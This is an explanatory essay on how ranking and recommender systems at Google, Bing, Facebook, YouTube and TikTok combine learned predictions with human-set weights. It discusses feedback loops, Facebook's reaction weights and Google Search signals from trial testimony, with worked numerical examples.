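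Zinkevich's alternative is to treat position as a signal during training. He advises engineers to add its effect to the score separately, without combining it with other signals, because the system doesn't yet know an item's position when it scores the item. Random swaps also help, because if the best items are always on top, engineers can't tell from the data whether people click on them for their quality or their position.

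### A loop that an A/B test misses

Live experiments don't reliably reveal feedback loops. Zinkevich describes an app store that tries a simple ranker, which predicts clicks only from each app's history with the exact query. In side-by-side comparisons and an A/B test, it behaves almost exactly like the current system, so the team launches it. Afterwards no new apps appear in the results, because the ranker doesn't show apps that have no history, and they can't build one without being shown.

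The test missed this because the old system was still showing new apps to most users, and the new ranker could learn from their clicks. A fair test would train the new ranker only on data from users who saw its own results, which Zinkevich says is very difficult. The team could therefore predict the launch's effect over a few weeks but not over a year.

For filters, he suggests accepting a small loss in exchange for clean data. A spam filter that blocks 75 percent of spam could let through a random 1 percent of all messages, train on those, and still block at least 74 percent of spam. In theory, the best solution for a ranker is a *bandit algorithm*, which shows some items partly to learn about them, as Bing did with new ads. Sculley and colleagues doubt that such algorithms can always handle the huge number of choices in a real system.

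### Loops between systems

Feedback loops are harder to find when they run through more than one system. One program on a shopping page might choose the products and another the reviews. If the second program starts choosing better reviews, people click on the products differently, and the product model learns from those clicks. Neither program reads the other's output, so a diagram of the software would show no connection between them. Sculley and colleagues call this a *hidden feedback loop*.

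*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, by Wager, Chamandy and colleagues at Stanford and Google, says that in large industrial systems, where networks of classifiers feed into each other, nobody can hope to understand in advance all the ways feedback may occur. In a deliberately exaggerated example, a search engine learns that "newsy" results get many clicks. It features the results it predicts are newsy, so they get more clicks and look even newsier.

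One method detects a feedback loop without tracing its path. Engineers add a small random number to each of today's predictions and check whether tomorrow's predictions depend on it. The random number is unrelated to anything else, so any dependence must come from feedback. Suppose they raise half of the predictions by 0.1 and lower the other half by 0.1, so that the two halves differ by 0.2. If tomorrow's predictions then differ by 0.06 on average, 30 percent of a change carries over to the next day. At that rate, a constant daily push of 1 point builds up to about 1.4 points. If more than 100 percent carried over, the effect would grow without limit.

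The random changes must be too small for users to notice, so the method needs a lot of data. If predictions naturally vary ten times as much as the added noise, chance variation would easily hide a 30 percent carry-over in 1,000 examples, but not in 50,000.

Wager and colleagues developed the detection method because Google was about to connect one of its search classifiers more closely to other predictive systems, and they feared this would create harmful feedback loops. Their pilot study added artificial feedback to historical data, so it tested the detector but doesn't show how common such loops are in Google's live systems.

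### Bing's advertising experiment

Stronger evidence comes from Microsoft. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) examined whether it would help to tell Bing's click model how attractive the top ad is when it predicts clicks on the second ad. They counted clicks on the second ad on 2,000 pages where the top ad's predicted click rate was below 15 percent and on 2,000 pages where it was higher.

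| Prediction for top ad | Clicks on second ad, all pages | Second ad with low prediction | Second ad with high prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Overall, people clicked more on the second ad when the top ad was attractive. But when the researchers separated second ads with low predictions from those with high ones, people in both groups clicked less when the top ad was attractive. This is most likely because some people are searching for something to buy. They click more on every ad, and their searches also bring up ads with higher predictions. Once we allow for this, an attractive top ad seems to take clicks from the one below it. The table illustrates the difficulty, but it includes so few clicks that chance could easily produce differences of this size, so it doesn't establish the effect.

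If the explanation is right, the extra signal would make the click model more accurate but would probably lose money. The model would lower its predictions for second ads on commercial searches. More of those ads would then miss the minimum score for a prominent place and move to the side of the page, where fewer people click. Bottou and colleagues concluded that "making sense out of such data is just too complex". *Causal Inference in the Presence of Interference in Sponsored Search Advertising*, a 2020 paper, reports no earlier formal analysis of such influences between ads.

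A more readable model would not have solved this problem. Bottou and colleagues described Bing's ad system as eight steps, leading from the user's intention to the query, bids, scores, clicks and revenue. The engineers understood the six steps they had designed, but they didn't know how an intention turns into a query or how people respond to a page of ads. Any prediction about clicks or revenue depends on those two steps, which the click model's weights don't describe.

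Engineers usually test a change with a live experiment, but each experiment required a finished version of the change and typically took a couple of months. Bottou and colleagues instead collected one set of randomized data that they could use to answer many questions. For five weeks, on 22 million result pages, they multiplied the minimum score for prominent ads by a random factor, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. They could then estimate what would have happened under a different rule by giving some pages more weight.

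A simplified version uses only two minimum scores, low and high, each on a random half of the pages. If pages with the low minimum average 0.5 clicks and pages with the high minimum average 0.4, a rule that used the low minimum 80 percent of the time would have averaged 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 clicks. Engineers can calculate this without running that rule or understanding why people click.

To check the method, the researchers also ran a separate group of pages with minimum scores about 18 percent lower. The estimates of ads shown, clicks and revenue closely matched the measurements. The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

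The method works only for changes similar to those already produced by the randomization, and its estimates quickly become uncertain outside that range. It also leaves out slower reactions, such as users learning to ignore ads or advertisers changing their bids. It therefore predicts short-term effects well, but engineers still have to watch for long-term feedback loops separately.

### What repeated retraining does to users

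Outsiders can't retrain a company's recommender for years to study the effects, so they use simulations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user chose one item based on their taste and the item's place in a recommended list. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with random lists and with ideal lists based on the users' true tastes.

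The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two users who have each chosen ten items, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under ideal lists, and then the effect faded. When they retrained at every step on all the earlier choices, the effect kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users liked their items. The users who lost most tended to be those whose choices had converged most.

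Users' tastes never changed in this simulation, so the feedback loop caused the convergence. The effect could be a different size in a real product. Simulated users always pick something, and on average they know 98 percent of an item's value to them before they choose it, so they have little to learn from a recommendation. *T-RECS*, a simulation tool from 2021, includes a version of this experiment, so others can vary these assumptions more easily.

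Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting observations differently to correct for what the recommender had shown. In a preliminary test, this made users less alike and better off. They advise companies to at least record which recommender was running when they collected each piece of data.

### Is any of this new?

Much of this technical debt also occurs in ordinary software. Sculley and colleagues trace several kinds of it to earlier work on ordinary code, and machine learning makes some of them worse.

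| Problem | Counterpart in hand-written software | What learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared consumers | Programs that use another team's code without telling it | Outputs can change each time the model trains |
| Underused signals | Packages that a program barely needs | A model may rely on a signal that engineers think is obsolete |
| Correction cascades | Patches on top of patches | Each correction is fitted to the errors of the model below |
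| Unstable signals | Tables that another team changes | The weights are fitted to the table's faults |
| Entanglement | Rules whose best settings depend on each other | Training can move every weight at once |
| Feedback loops | Website owners who adapt to a ranking formula | The system learns from its own effects without anyone's decision |

Leftover code can be dangerous even without machine learning. The paper's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

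Google's hand-written signals also had feedback loops. In his January 2025 call, according to notes published by the US Department of Justice, Nayak described a signal named Anchor, which scored a page partly by how many others linked to it. Advertisers responded by building large sites of useless pages to appear in search results and earn money from ads. Anchor had changed the web it measured, but Google's engineers could see the problem, and they had to develop new signals to promote better pages. A model that retrains on clicks every day might have adapted to the useless pages before anyone noticed.

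Entanglement is the hardest case to judge. In the example with links and visits, the best weight on links was 20 with visits in the formula and 26 without, whether a person or a computer sets it. If engineers delete the visits term from a hand-tuned formula, the weight on links stays at 20 until somebody changes it, so they can say exactly what the deletion did. Refitting a learned model moves the weight to 26, which gives better scores but makes the effect of the deletion harder to explain.

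Sculley's group compared learned systems with software in general, but a search company's alternative to a learned ranker is a very large set of hand-written rules. Zinkevich, also at Google, compares those two options and prefers learning. He thinks that simple rules are fine for a first version of a product, but that complex ones are impossible to maintain and a learned model is easier to update. No published measurement settles the matter. Sculley and colleagues admit that technical debt has no strict unit, and that a team's speed is poor evidence of low debt because the debt's full effects appear only later.

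Engineers can also blame the model for faults it did not cause. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, drew on more than twelve years of keeping Google's machine learning running to invent a failure at an online yarn shop. Customers complain about odd search results and revenue falls. The engineer on duty suspects the ranking model, but it has trained normally on new data. She has to talk to support, finance and the retail managers to learn that the weather is warm, people want lighter yarn, and the supplier has run out of it, so the model can recommend only what is left.

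Underwood thinks learned systems often fail in the same ways as other large distributed systems. He considers model quality particularly hard to monitor and says the public is often the first to notice a problem. Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing average predictions with average outcomes within different groups of cases, and setting off an alarm when the system takes some action unusually often. The first check would not catch the loop with the two currency converters, because a model that predicts 20 percent for A in first place and 11 percent for B in second matches the actual outcomes in both cases.

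## Facebook and YouTube: learned predictions under weights set by people

In social feeds, much as in Google's ad auction, learned models make predictions and people set the weights on them. Someone who sees a post on Facebook may like it, comment on it, share it or report it. No single action shows whether the post was worth seeing, so Facebook's models predict each one separately, and a formula called a *value model* combines the predictions into one score.

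### Adding up predicted actions

Facebook (2021) published the formula for its News Feed in an engineering post:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is a prediction about one viewer and one post, such as the probability that the viewer will like it, and each w is the weight on that action. The example below uses invented weights and predictions for two posts.

| Action | Weight | Holiday photo | Debate about parking |
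|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Comment | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Share | 5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Report | −50 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Score | | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The photo ranks first. If someone at the company raises the weight on comments from 5 to 15, the photo's score rises to 0.37 and the debate's to 0.50, so the debate ranks first. The posts tie at a weight of 8.5. An engineer who has the predictions can work this out by hand. But if the model predicts a 3 percent chance of a comment on the debate and the true chance is 2 percent, the debate should score only 0.35 at the new weight and stay in second place. The engineer could not detect this error by examining the value model.

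On Facebook, more than 1,000 posts a day are eligible for the average user's feed. A lightweight model picks about 500 of them, and neural networks then score these one by one, each network predicting several actions. The value model adds up the predictions, and a last pass applies rules such as not showing several videos in a row. According to the engineering post, Facebook guides the weights with surveys that ask people which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time. The weights can also differ between viewers, since some people express themselves by liking and others by commenting.

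Facebook says an advantage of adding the predictions is that an action a person rarely takes hardly affects the ranking, because its prediction is close to zero. This is true only while the weights are moderate. With a weight of 15, a 3 percent chance of a comment contributes 0.45 of the debate's 0.50 points.

### From three factors to 10,000 signals

Facebook's early ranking formula, EdgeRank, was much simpler. The tutorial *Facebook News Feed Algorithm* lists its three factors as affinity, edge weight and time decay. An "edge" was an interaction with a post, such as a comment. Affinity measured how close the viewer was to the person who interacted, edge weight depended on the kind of interaction, and time decay reduced the value of older interactions. EdgeRank is usually written as multiplying the three factors for each edge and adding up the results. If affinity is 0.8, a comment has a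 weight of 4 and the decay factor is 0.5, the comment adds 1.6 points. The same comment from a distant acquaintance, with an affinity of 0.1, adds 0.2.

EdgeRank weighted actions people had already taken on a post, so engineers could check every number in it against a record. The value model weights predictions of what the viewer may do next, which engineers can check only on average, by measuring their calibration.

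Secondary accounts disagree about when Facebook made the switch. *How does facebook rank news feed?* dates the end of EdgeRank to 2011, but the tutorial describes it as still in use in 2015. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the early feed favoured friends' updates, such as a new photo or a change in relationship status, and the company shifted it towards likes and clicks in the early 2010s.

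Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook's predictions could use more than 10,000 signals by 2021. Outsiders know some of the weights because this article and one in the Wall Street Journal drew on internal Facebook documents.

### Points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe how the company scored "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without text 5, and a significant comment or share 30. Facebook multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people interacting were friends, group members or strangers.

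These points measured success after people had acted. A value model with the same weights adds up the points for predicted actions instead, so it puts the posts with the most expected points at the top.

Zuckerberg cited research showing that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Internally, Facebook was also worried that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. It changed the weights without knowing for sure why they had declined. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the decline and "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professional content had contributed.

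The two newspapers report these changes and results:

| Date | Change | What Facebook measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Emoji reactions count as five likes | In 2019, more misinformation and toxicity among posts that drew angry reactions |
| January 2018 | MSI becomes the goal | Less time spent, a slower fall in comments, mostly more daily users, but lower quality in user surveys |
| 2018 | Reactions cut to four likes | No result reported |
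| Spring 2020 | For civic and health posts, less weight on expected comments and shares further down a chain of reshares | Less false content in early tests |
| 2020 | Reactions cut to 1.5 likes | No result reported |
| September 2020 | Angry cut to zero, love and sad set at two likes | Less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, with no change in activity |
| January 2021 | Maximum weight on live video cut from 600 to 60 | No result reported |

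Facebook had predicted some of the 2018 results. Zuckerberg said people would spend less time on the site, and they did. The company also warned that publishers would probably lose readers. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic was 13 percent lower than in the previous six months, and Breitbart's was 46 percent lower. These figures cover all their traffic, so Facebook may not account for the whole decline.

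Facebook did not foresee how far publishers and political parties would change what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent because of the new ranking. A value model can score only posts that exist, so it cannot predict what people will write once they learn which posts do well.

An A/B test would probably have missed this too. Publishers write the same posts for both groups, so the groups differ only in how Facebook ranks those posts. Publishers have little reason to adapt until the new ranking reaches most of their readers. The app store that stopped showing new apps had a similar problem, because most of its users still had the old ranker during the test.

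Facebook's August 2018 tests could therefore show fairly reliably how the weights affected comments and daily users, but not how they affected the supply of posts. Measurements from outside the company are even weaker evidence. NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, found more articles on divisive topics about 14 months after the change. Nieman Lab, which reported on the study, cautioned that these might have risen without help from the ranking.

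### The weight on anger

Facebook's staff suspected part of the problem early on. One warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the Post's emphasis on anger, because the same weight applied to all five new reactions, including love. Facebook had reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like and so shows stronger feeling. The weight was easy to explain, but by using it Facebook was treating all strong feelings as equally desirable.

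A small part of the formula could matter a lot for certain posts. Merrill and Oremus give weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry ones. At five points per reaction, anger accounted for about 2.1 billion points, or less than 2 percent of the three actions' total. But for a post with a 2 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of an angry reaction, anger would supply 0.15 of the 0.17 points. Cutting the weight to zero would remove most of that post's score and barely change a typical post's.

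This fits what happened in September 2020, when users saw less misinformation and stayed just as active. Facebook could have found this out sooner, and the delay had more to do with its goals than with anyone's ability to understand the formula. By July 2019, staff were circulating a proposal to reduce the weights on several reactions, which they thought would be easier than building a model to identify toxic comments. Managers rejected it at the last minute because they didn't want to distinguish between emotions. Staff also proposed putting less weight on expected comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, for all kinds of posts. In 2020 Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but according to an internal memo he would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

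Facebook could demote a post that its models classified as harmful by halving its score, but this didn't work on the highest-scoring posts. In 2019 a data scientist discovered, to the staff's surprise, that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion. Half a billion still put a post at the top of the feed, and Facebook would have had to divide by millions to bring it down to an ordinary score.

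A weighted sum of probabilities can't come close to a billion when the largest weight is 600, so the formula in use must have contained more than the sum Facebook published in 2021, perhaps multipliers or predicted numbers of later shares. Engineers could read each boost and demotion, but they hadn't checked how large the combined boosts could become.

### YouTube's two networks

YouTube began with a single main objective. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one deep network that finds candidate videos and another that ranks them. The first treats recommendation as a classification problem, with a class for each video, and learns which video the user is likely to watch next. According to the notes in *Covington 2016*, it replaced matrix factorization, an older method that learns an embedding for each user and each video and multiplies the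 two. The network could also use other features of the user. PyImageSearch (2023) reports that the models had about a billion parameters and were trained on hundreds of billions of examples.

The second network ranked videos mainly by expected watch time per showing, because ranking by click-through rate tends to promote deceptive videos that people don't finish (*Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)*, 2017). It therefore learned to predict weighted clicks, the term Zhao, Hong and colleagues use in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019) for clicks counted in proportion to the time watched.

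Suppose YouTube shows a cooking video 100 times, and 5 people click and watch for 4 minutes each. Training counts this as 20 weighted clicks against 95 showings without a click. The odds are 20/95, or 0.21, which is close to the true average of 0.20 minutes per showing. A video with a misleading thumbnail might get twice as many clicks but rank lower, because 10 clicks of 1 minute each give odds of only 10/90, or 0.11.

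In this design, people chose the objective and kept revising it, while the network did nearly everything else. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the paper's statement that live A/B tests constantly guided changes to the final objective. In April 2019, the company was still working to define "quality", according to the headline of Bergen and Shaw's *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (2019).

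### Several predictions from shared experts

The ranker that Zhao and colleagues described that year predicted several actions for each of a few hundred candidates. The predictions covered both engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings.

Training a separate network for each action would be expensive. The usual alternative is to let all the predictions share the same lower layers, but this can make them worse if the actions have little in common. YouTube instead used several small networks, called *experts*, and gave each prediction task its own *gate*, which decides how much of each expert to use. For task k, the combined output is:

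fᵏ(x) = g₁ᵏ(x)f₁(x) + g₂ᵏ(x)f₂(x) + … + gₙᵏ(x)fₙ(x)

Here fᵢ is the output of expert i, and the gate's values for a task add up to 1. If two experts output 2 and −1, a task that weights them 90 and 10 percent gets 1.7, and a task that weights them 30 and 70 percent gets −0.1. In the real system the outputs are lists of numbers, and the gates depend on the user and the video.

In live experiments on YouTube, Zhao and colleagues compared this design with one that uses shared lower layers. All changes are relative to the smaller network with shared layers.

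| Design | Multiplications per prediction | Engagement (time watching recommended videos) | Satisfaction (survey ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network with shared layers | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

At each size, the experts improved both measures. The engineers also plotted how much each task used each expert, and found that the satisfaction tasks tended to rely on a small group of experts, while some engagement tasks shared several. The plot shows which predictions depend on the same part of the network, but not what any expert has learned.

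Inspecting the gates in this way also helped engineers fix a fault in training. In about 20 percent of cases, the trained gates gave most experts a share close to zero, and the affected predictions got worse. Setting an expert's share to zero at random 10 percent of the time during training eliminated the problem. As with the irreproducible ad networks, engineers could fix the fault without knowing what the weights meant.

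To correct for position bias, the ranker used a small side network whose only inputs were position and device type. It added this network's output to the main network's before converting the sum into a probability. When ranking new videos, the system treated position as missing. The side network raised engagement by 0.24 percent, while giving position to the main network as an ordinary input lowered it by 0.07 percent. These results support Zinkevich's advice to keep position separate from the other signals, although Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error.

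### Multiplying instead of adding

YouTube's ranker combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that people tuned by hand for the best results on engagement and satisfaction. The paper gives no values. With two predictions, such a formula might be:

score = watch time × (like probability)^w

Suppose a user is likely to watch video X for 10 minutes and video Y for 8, and has a 2 percent chance of liking X and a 4 percent chance of liking Y. At w = 0.2, Y's score is 0.8 × 2^0.2 = 0.92 times X's, so X ranks first. At w = 0.5, it is 1.13 times X's, so Y ranks first.

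One practical advantage of multiplying predictions is that if a new model doubles every predicted like probability, all scores rise by the same factor and the order doesn't change. Under Facebook's sum, the order can change. In the example with the photo and the debate, doubling every predicted comment probability would have the same effect as raising the weight on comments from 5 to 10, which is enough to put the debate first. When predictions are added, retraining a model can therefore change the ranking as much as editing a weight.

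Like the engineers who worked on ads, Zhao and colleagues often found that offline and live results disagreed, so they preferred simpler models. YouTube kept using this type of multitask model. Gilmer, Wei and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* that larger versions were more likely to fail in training because the loss grew instead of shrinking.

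### TikTok's formula and what the companies disclose

TikTok appears to use a sum much like Facebook's. In December 2021 the New York Times reported on an internal document, which, according to *What makes TikTok tick*, the company confirmed was authentic. It gave this simplified formula:

Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

The report didn't define the terms. P is presumably a predicted probability, E an expected amount and V the value that TikTok places on the action. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the description "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" in an email quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). The document described a part of the system that TikTok had in common with its competitors, but McAuley noted that it gave little detail about how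 TikTok makes its predictions.

Companies usually leave the weights out of their public descriptions, although Twitter published its weights in 2023. YouTube's help page for video makers groups its signals under appeal (whether people choose to watch), engagement (whether they keep watching) and satisfaction (whether they enjoy it), but gives no formula or weights. YouTube's research papers give more detail about the models but not about the weights. Meta, Facebook's parent company, described the structure of its very large ads model in November 2025. Its public formula for the Facebook feed has no numbers and dates from January 2021, so it is weak evidence of how Meta combines predictions five years later.

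### Control with and without foresight

This design arguably preserves what matters most about a hand-written formula. *how facebook algorithm works* argues that Facebook's ranking is not a total mystery, because employees decide what data the software may use and what its goals should be. The dispute over angry reactions is good evidence for this. Staff could see the weight given to those reactions, disagree about whether it was justified, change it and measure the result. If a single network had learned to predict long-term use directly from the raw data, there would have been no such weight, and an engineer would first have had to find out whether anger influenced the ranking at all.

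Merrill and Oremus found, however, that Facebook repeatedly adjusted its weights only after those weights had caused harm. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but the platform had become too complex for it to understand how the 2018 change might backfire.

The record supports both views, but it doesn't show that opaque models caused the lack of foresight in 2018. The process was readable at every step. Posts that provoked arguments drew comments, the models predicted those comments, and the formula ranked the posts higher. Publishers could have learned to provoke comments under EdgeRank too, which also gave weight to comments. Facebook lacked a good account of how people would respond, and more readable neural networks would not have supplied one.

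Some weights also involve less human judgment than the design suggests. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou all combined predictions with a formula designed by people but used search methods to set its weights. YouTube had done the same before it replaced its formula with a small learned model. One such method, Bayesian optimization, tries some settings and uses the results to choose which to try next. A weight found this way, like some constants in Google's hand-tuned ranking function, may have no justification except that it improved a particular measure.

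Opaque predictions cause trouble when the models change but the weights stay fixed. Wu and colleagues report that a change to YouTube's model architecture moved one of the company's secondary measures by 13.15 percent, although nobody had decided to change that measure's importance. After YouTube began adjusting the weights automatically to keep the balance between its goals steady, the same architecture change moved the measure by only 1.46 percent. People still used live experiments to set the limits on these adjustments.

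## Google Search since 2015: learned signals inside a hand-built frame

Google Search, like Facebook, combines the outputs of learned models in a formula that people control, but many of the other inputs to Google's formula are signals that engineers designed themselves. In October 2023, Amit Mehta, the judge in the government's antitrust case, asked Pandu Nayak whether each of the language models he had described replaced the one before it or ran on top of it. Nayak replied that Google does not turn ranking over to the models, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023). Google keeps a series of ranking functions that its engineers understand, and the models supply "additional signals" to them. The functions balance these signals against each other and against older ones, such as page quality. Nayak said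 this leaves Google "a modicum of control" over the results.

Under cross-examination that afternoon, Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it would be risky for Google or anyone else to hand everything to a deep learning system, because such a system is very hard to control. The government's lawyer had just shown him a Google presentation from 2019. One slide included the question "Are we turning ranking entirely over to deep learning?" The answer was no, and the reason began with "Still a black box". Google's staff wrote the presentation before the government filed its case, so it is better evidence of the company's reasons than anything a witness said at the trial.

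### From the index to the top thirty

Google's index works like the one at the back of a book. For each word, it holds a list of the pages on which the word occurs. To answer "laptop reviews", the system goes down the lists for "laptop" and "reviews" and keeps the pages on both. The lists are too long to read to the end, so Google sorts them to put pages that are likely to be good near the top. In the past it used PageRank for this. The system stops when it has tens of thousands of pages, so it may not reach a useful page on an obscure site if that page is too far down the lists.

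RankEmbed, a learned model, adds a few more pages to those found through the word lists. It represents queries and pages as embeddings, or lists of numbers, in the same space and fetches the pages closest to the query, so a page can qualify without containing the user's words. Engineers can explain a match in the word lists by pointing to the words, but they can explain a RankEmbed match only as a similarity between two embeddings.

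Signals for topic, quality and location, among others, then reduce the tens of thousands of pages to several hundred. The models that need the most computing power run last. RankBrain, the neural network that Google launched in 2015, adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 pages, because running it on hundreds would take too much computation.

This order of work limits the damage RankBrain can do. Even if it badly misjudges a query, it can't bring in a page that the earlier stages ranked 200th, which largely prevents absurd results. But most users see only about ten results, and a model that can reorder thirty pages could in principle replace all ten with mediocre ones.

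### Navboost: a very large table of clicks

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 7 (Afternoon Session)* (2023), Eric Lehman, who worked on search quality at Google for about 17 years, explained why the company needs data on what users do. He said a person can easily tell whether a page is relevant to a query by reading it, but a computer can't read in that sense, so Google shows pages to people and watches how they react.

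Navboost, which dates from about 2005, is Google's main store of these reactions. Lehman called it a big table. The US Department of Justice published notes from a January 2025 call with Nayak that likewise describe a lookup table of how often users clicked on each page for each query. The table covers the past 13 months, with separate counts for different places and for phones and desktop computers.

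A Google newsletter from 2014 shows why the company splits the table. People who typed "Norton Pub" on a desktop computer meant the publishing company, but people on phones wanted a pub. Two of the three results that phone users clicked most were about a pub in Rochester, New York, so they wouldn't help someone in California. An engineer investigating a complaint about these results can look up the query, see where the clicks came from, and count clicks from Rochester separately.

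The numbers in Navboost are computed from data, and there are too many for anyone to read them all. But each has a plain meaning that an engineer can check against the search logs, because Navboost mostly just counts its data. A model becomes hard to understand because of how it combines its data, so the owners of a ranking system can let data determine much of the ranking and still understand any single entry.

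Counting clicks has limits. Old pages tend to have more clicks than new ones because they have had longer to collect them, and Google has to compensate. Rare queries have few clicks or none, and a small number of clicks is a noisy signal.

In 2017 Google cut the table from 18 months of data to 13 and found no meaningful change in the quality of results. Before the launch, evaluators compared old and new results side by side. In a live experiment, Google also merged the two versions' results into one list and used people's clicks to decide which version did better. The engineers could have described exactly what data they were deleting, but they needed experiments to learn whether deleting it would make results worse.

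### What the language models add

Unlike RankBrain, the later model DeepRank takes word order into account. It uses BERT, a language model that Google's researchers published in 2018, which gives each word an embedding that depends on the words around it. In Nayak's example, "the animal didn't cross the road because it was tired", BERT places the embedding of "it" close to that of "animal". If the sentence ends with "too wide" instead, "it" refers to the road, and its embedding changes.

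Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that DeepRank was the largest single improvement to Search since RankBrain. In Google's evaluation, the old system answered the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy" with a reasonable page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, the top result explained whether a friend or relative may collect a patient's medicine, which is what the user wanted to know.

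Google can show many such improvements without being able to say what the network has learned. An internal newsletter said that good ranking takes both an understanding of language and knowledge of the world. It suggested that DeepRank could learn language and common sense, but had nowhere near the capacity to learn everything that shapes users' preferences. When the government's lawyer asked about this, Nayak, the head of search quality, said he was confident that the network had learned something about both. But he said he would be "hard-pressed" to give a crisp statement, and he agreed with the lawyer that this was the black box. He could only infer DeepRank's abilities from its design and results.

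Google's accounts of RankEmbed seem to conflict. In 2023 Nayak said that it retrieved some really great pages, particularly for rare queries. According to notes of his 2025 call, it is very good on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. Both may be true. When RankEmbed adds pages to those from the word lists, it can find pages that use different words from the query, and later stages can discard its bad suggestions. On its own, it would lack both the pages from the word lists and this filtering. If this explanation is right, the hand-built frame makes the results better as well as easier to understand.

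These models also change over time. Google has to retrain RankBrain regularly on new searches, because otherwise it would not reflect recent events. As at Facebook, retraining can change the ranking even if the formula stays the same.

### Curves and thresholds

Hyung-Jin Kim said on a call in February 2025 that almost every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank is hand-crafted. According to notes of the call published by the US Department of Justice, engineers study the data, choose the shape of a curve and work out where its threshold should be. In the extreme case, they pick the midpoint by eye, but for most signals they run a regression on page content, users' clicks and raters' labels.

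The usual curve is a *sigmoid*, which is low and flat at first, rises steeply around a midpoint and then levels off. Suppose an engineer wants a signal for how long people stay on a page before they return to the results. With t as the number of seconds, she might choose:

signal = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 30)/10))

A 10-second visit gives a signal of 0.12, a 30-second visit 0.50 and a 50-second visit 0.88. An hour counts for hardly more than a minute, so a page gains little from visitors who leave it open. If an engineer moves the midpoint from 30 seconds to 40, the signal for a 30-second visit falls to 0.27. A regression may have chosen both constants, but she can draw the curve, see how it treats any visit, and change it.

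Kim named three fundamental signals, which Google calls A, B and C. *Anchors* are the links that point to a page, *body* is the words on the page, and *clicks* covers how long users stayed on the page before going back to the results. Engineers combine at least these three signals into a topicality score, T*, which measures how relevant a page is to the query. They worked on the score constantly until about 2020.

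A separate score, Q*, measures how trustworthy a page is. It depends mostly on the site and seldom on the query, though for a very technical query Google may prefer a more technical site to a good general one. PageRank, once Google's best-known signal, is now one input to Q*. Kim described PageRank as a measure of a page's distance from a known good source.

Google's engineers value this design because they can change how a signal behaves in unusual cases, for instance after criticism in the press. Nayak recalled reports that the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier. Google changed its ranking so that reliable pages appeared first. A general rule favouring varied results could have made the results for this query worse, although variety is useful for "Michael Jordan", a name that many people share. As with laptop reviews and turkey recipes, the engineers had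 to decide which queries each signal should matter for.

### Comparing two pages signal by signal

According to the US Department of Justice notes, each top-level signal on Nayak's debugging screen is a linear combination of the logarithms of raw signals, such as counts of links or clicks. Google designs the top-level signals to be *monotonic*, meaning an increase in a raw signal always moves the ranking in the same direction.

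The example below applies this form to two pages from the laptop search, the old buying guide A and the new review B. The numbers and weights are invented, and the logarithms are to base 2, so log 8 is 3 and log 64 is 6.

topicality = 0.5 × log(links) + 2 × log(word matches) + 1 × log(seconds per visit)

| | Guide A | Review B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 64 | 8 | |
| Word matches | 4 | 8 | |
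| Seconds per visit | 32 | 64 | |
| Topicality | 12.0 | 13.5 | +1.5 |
| Page quality | 5.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| DeepRank | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| Total | 17.5 | 18.5 | +1.0 |

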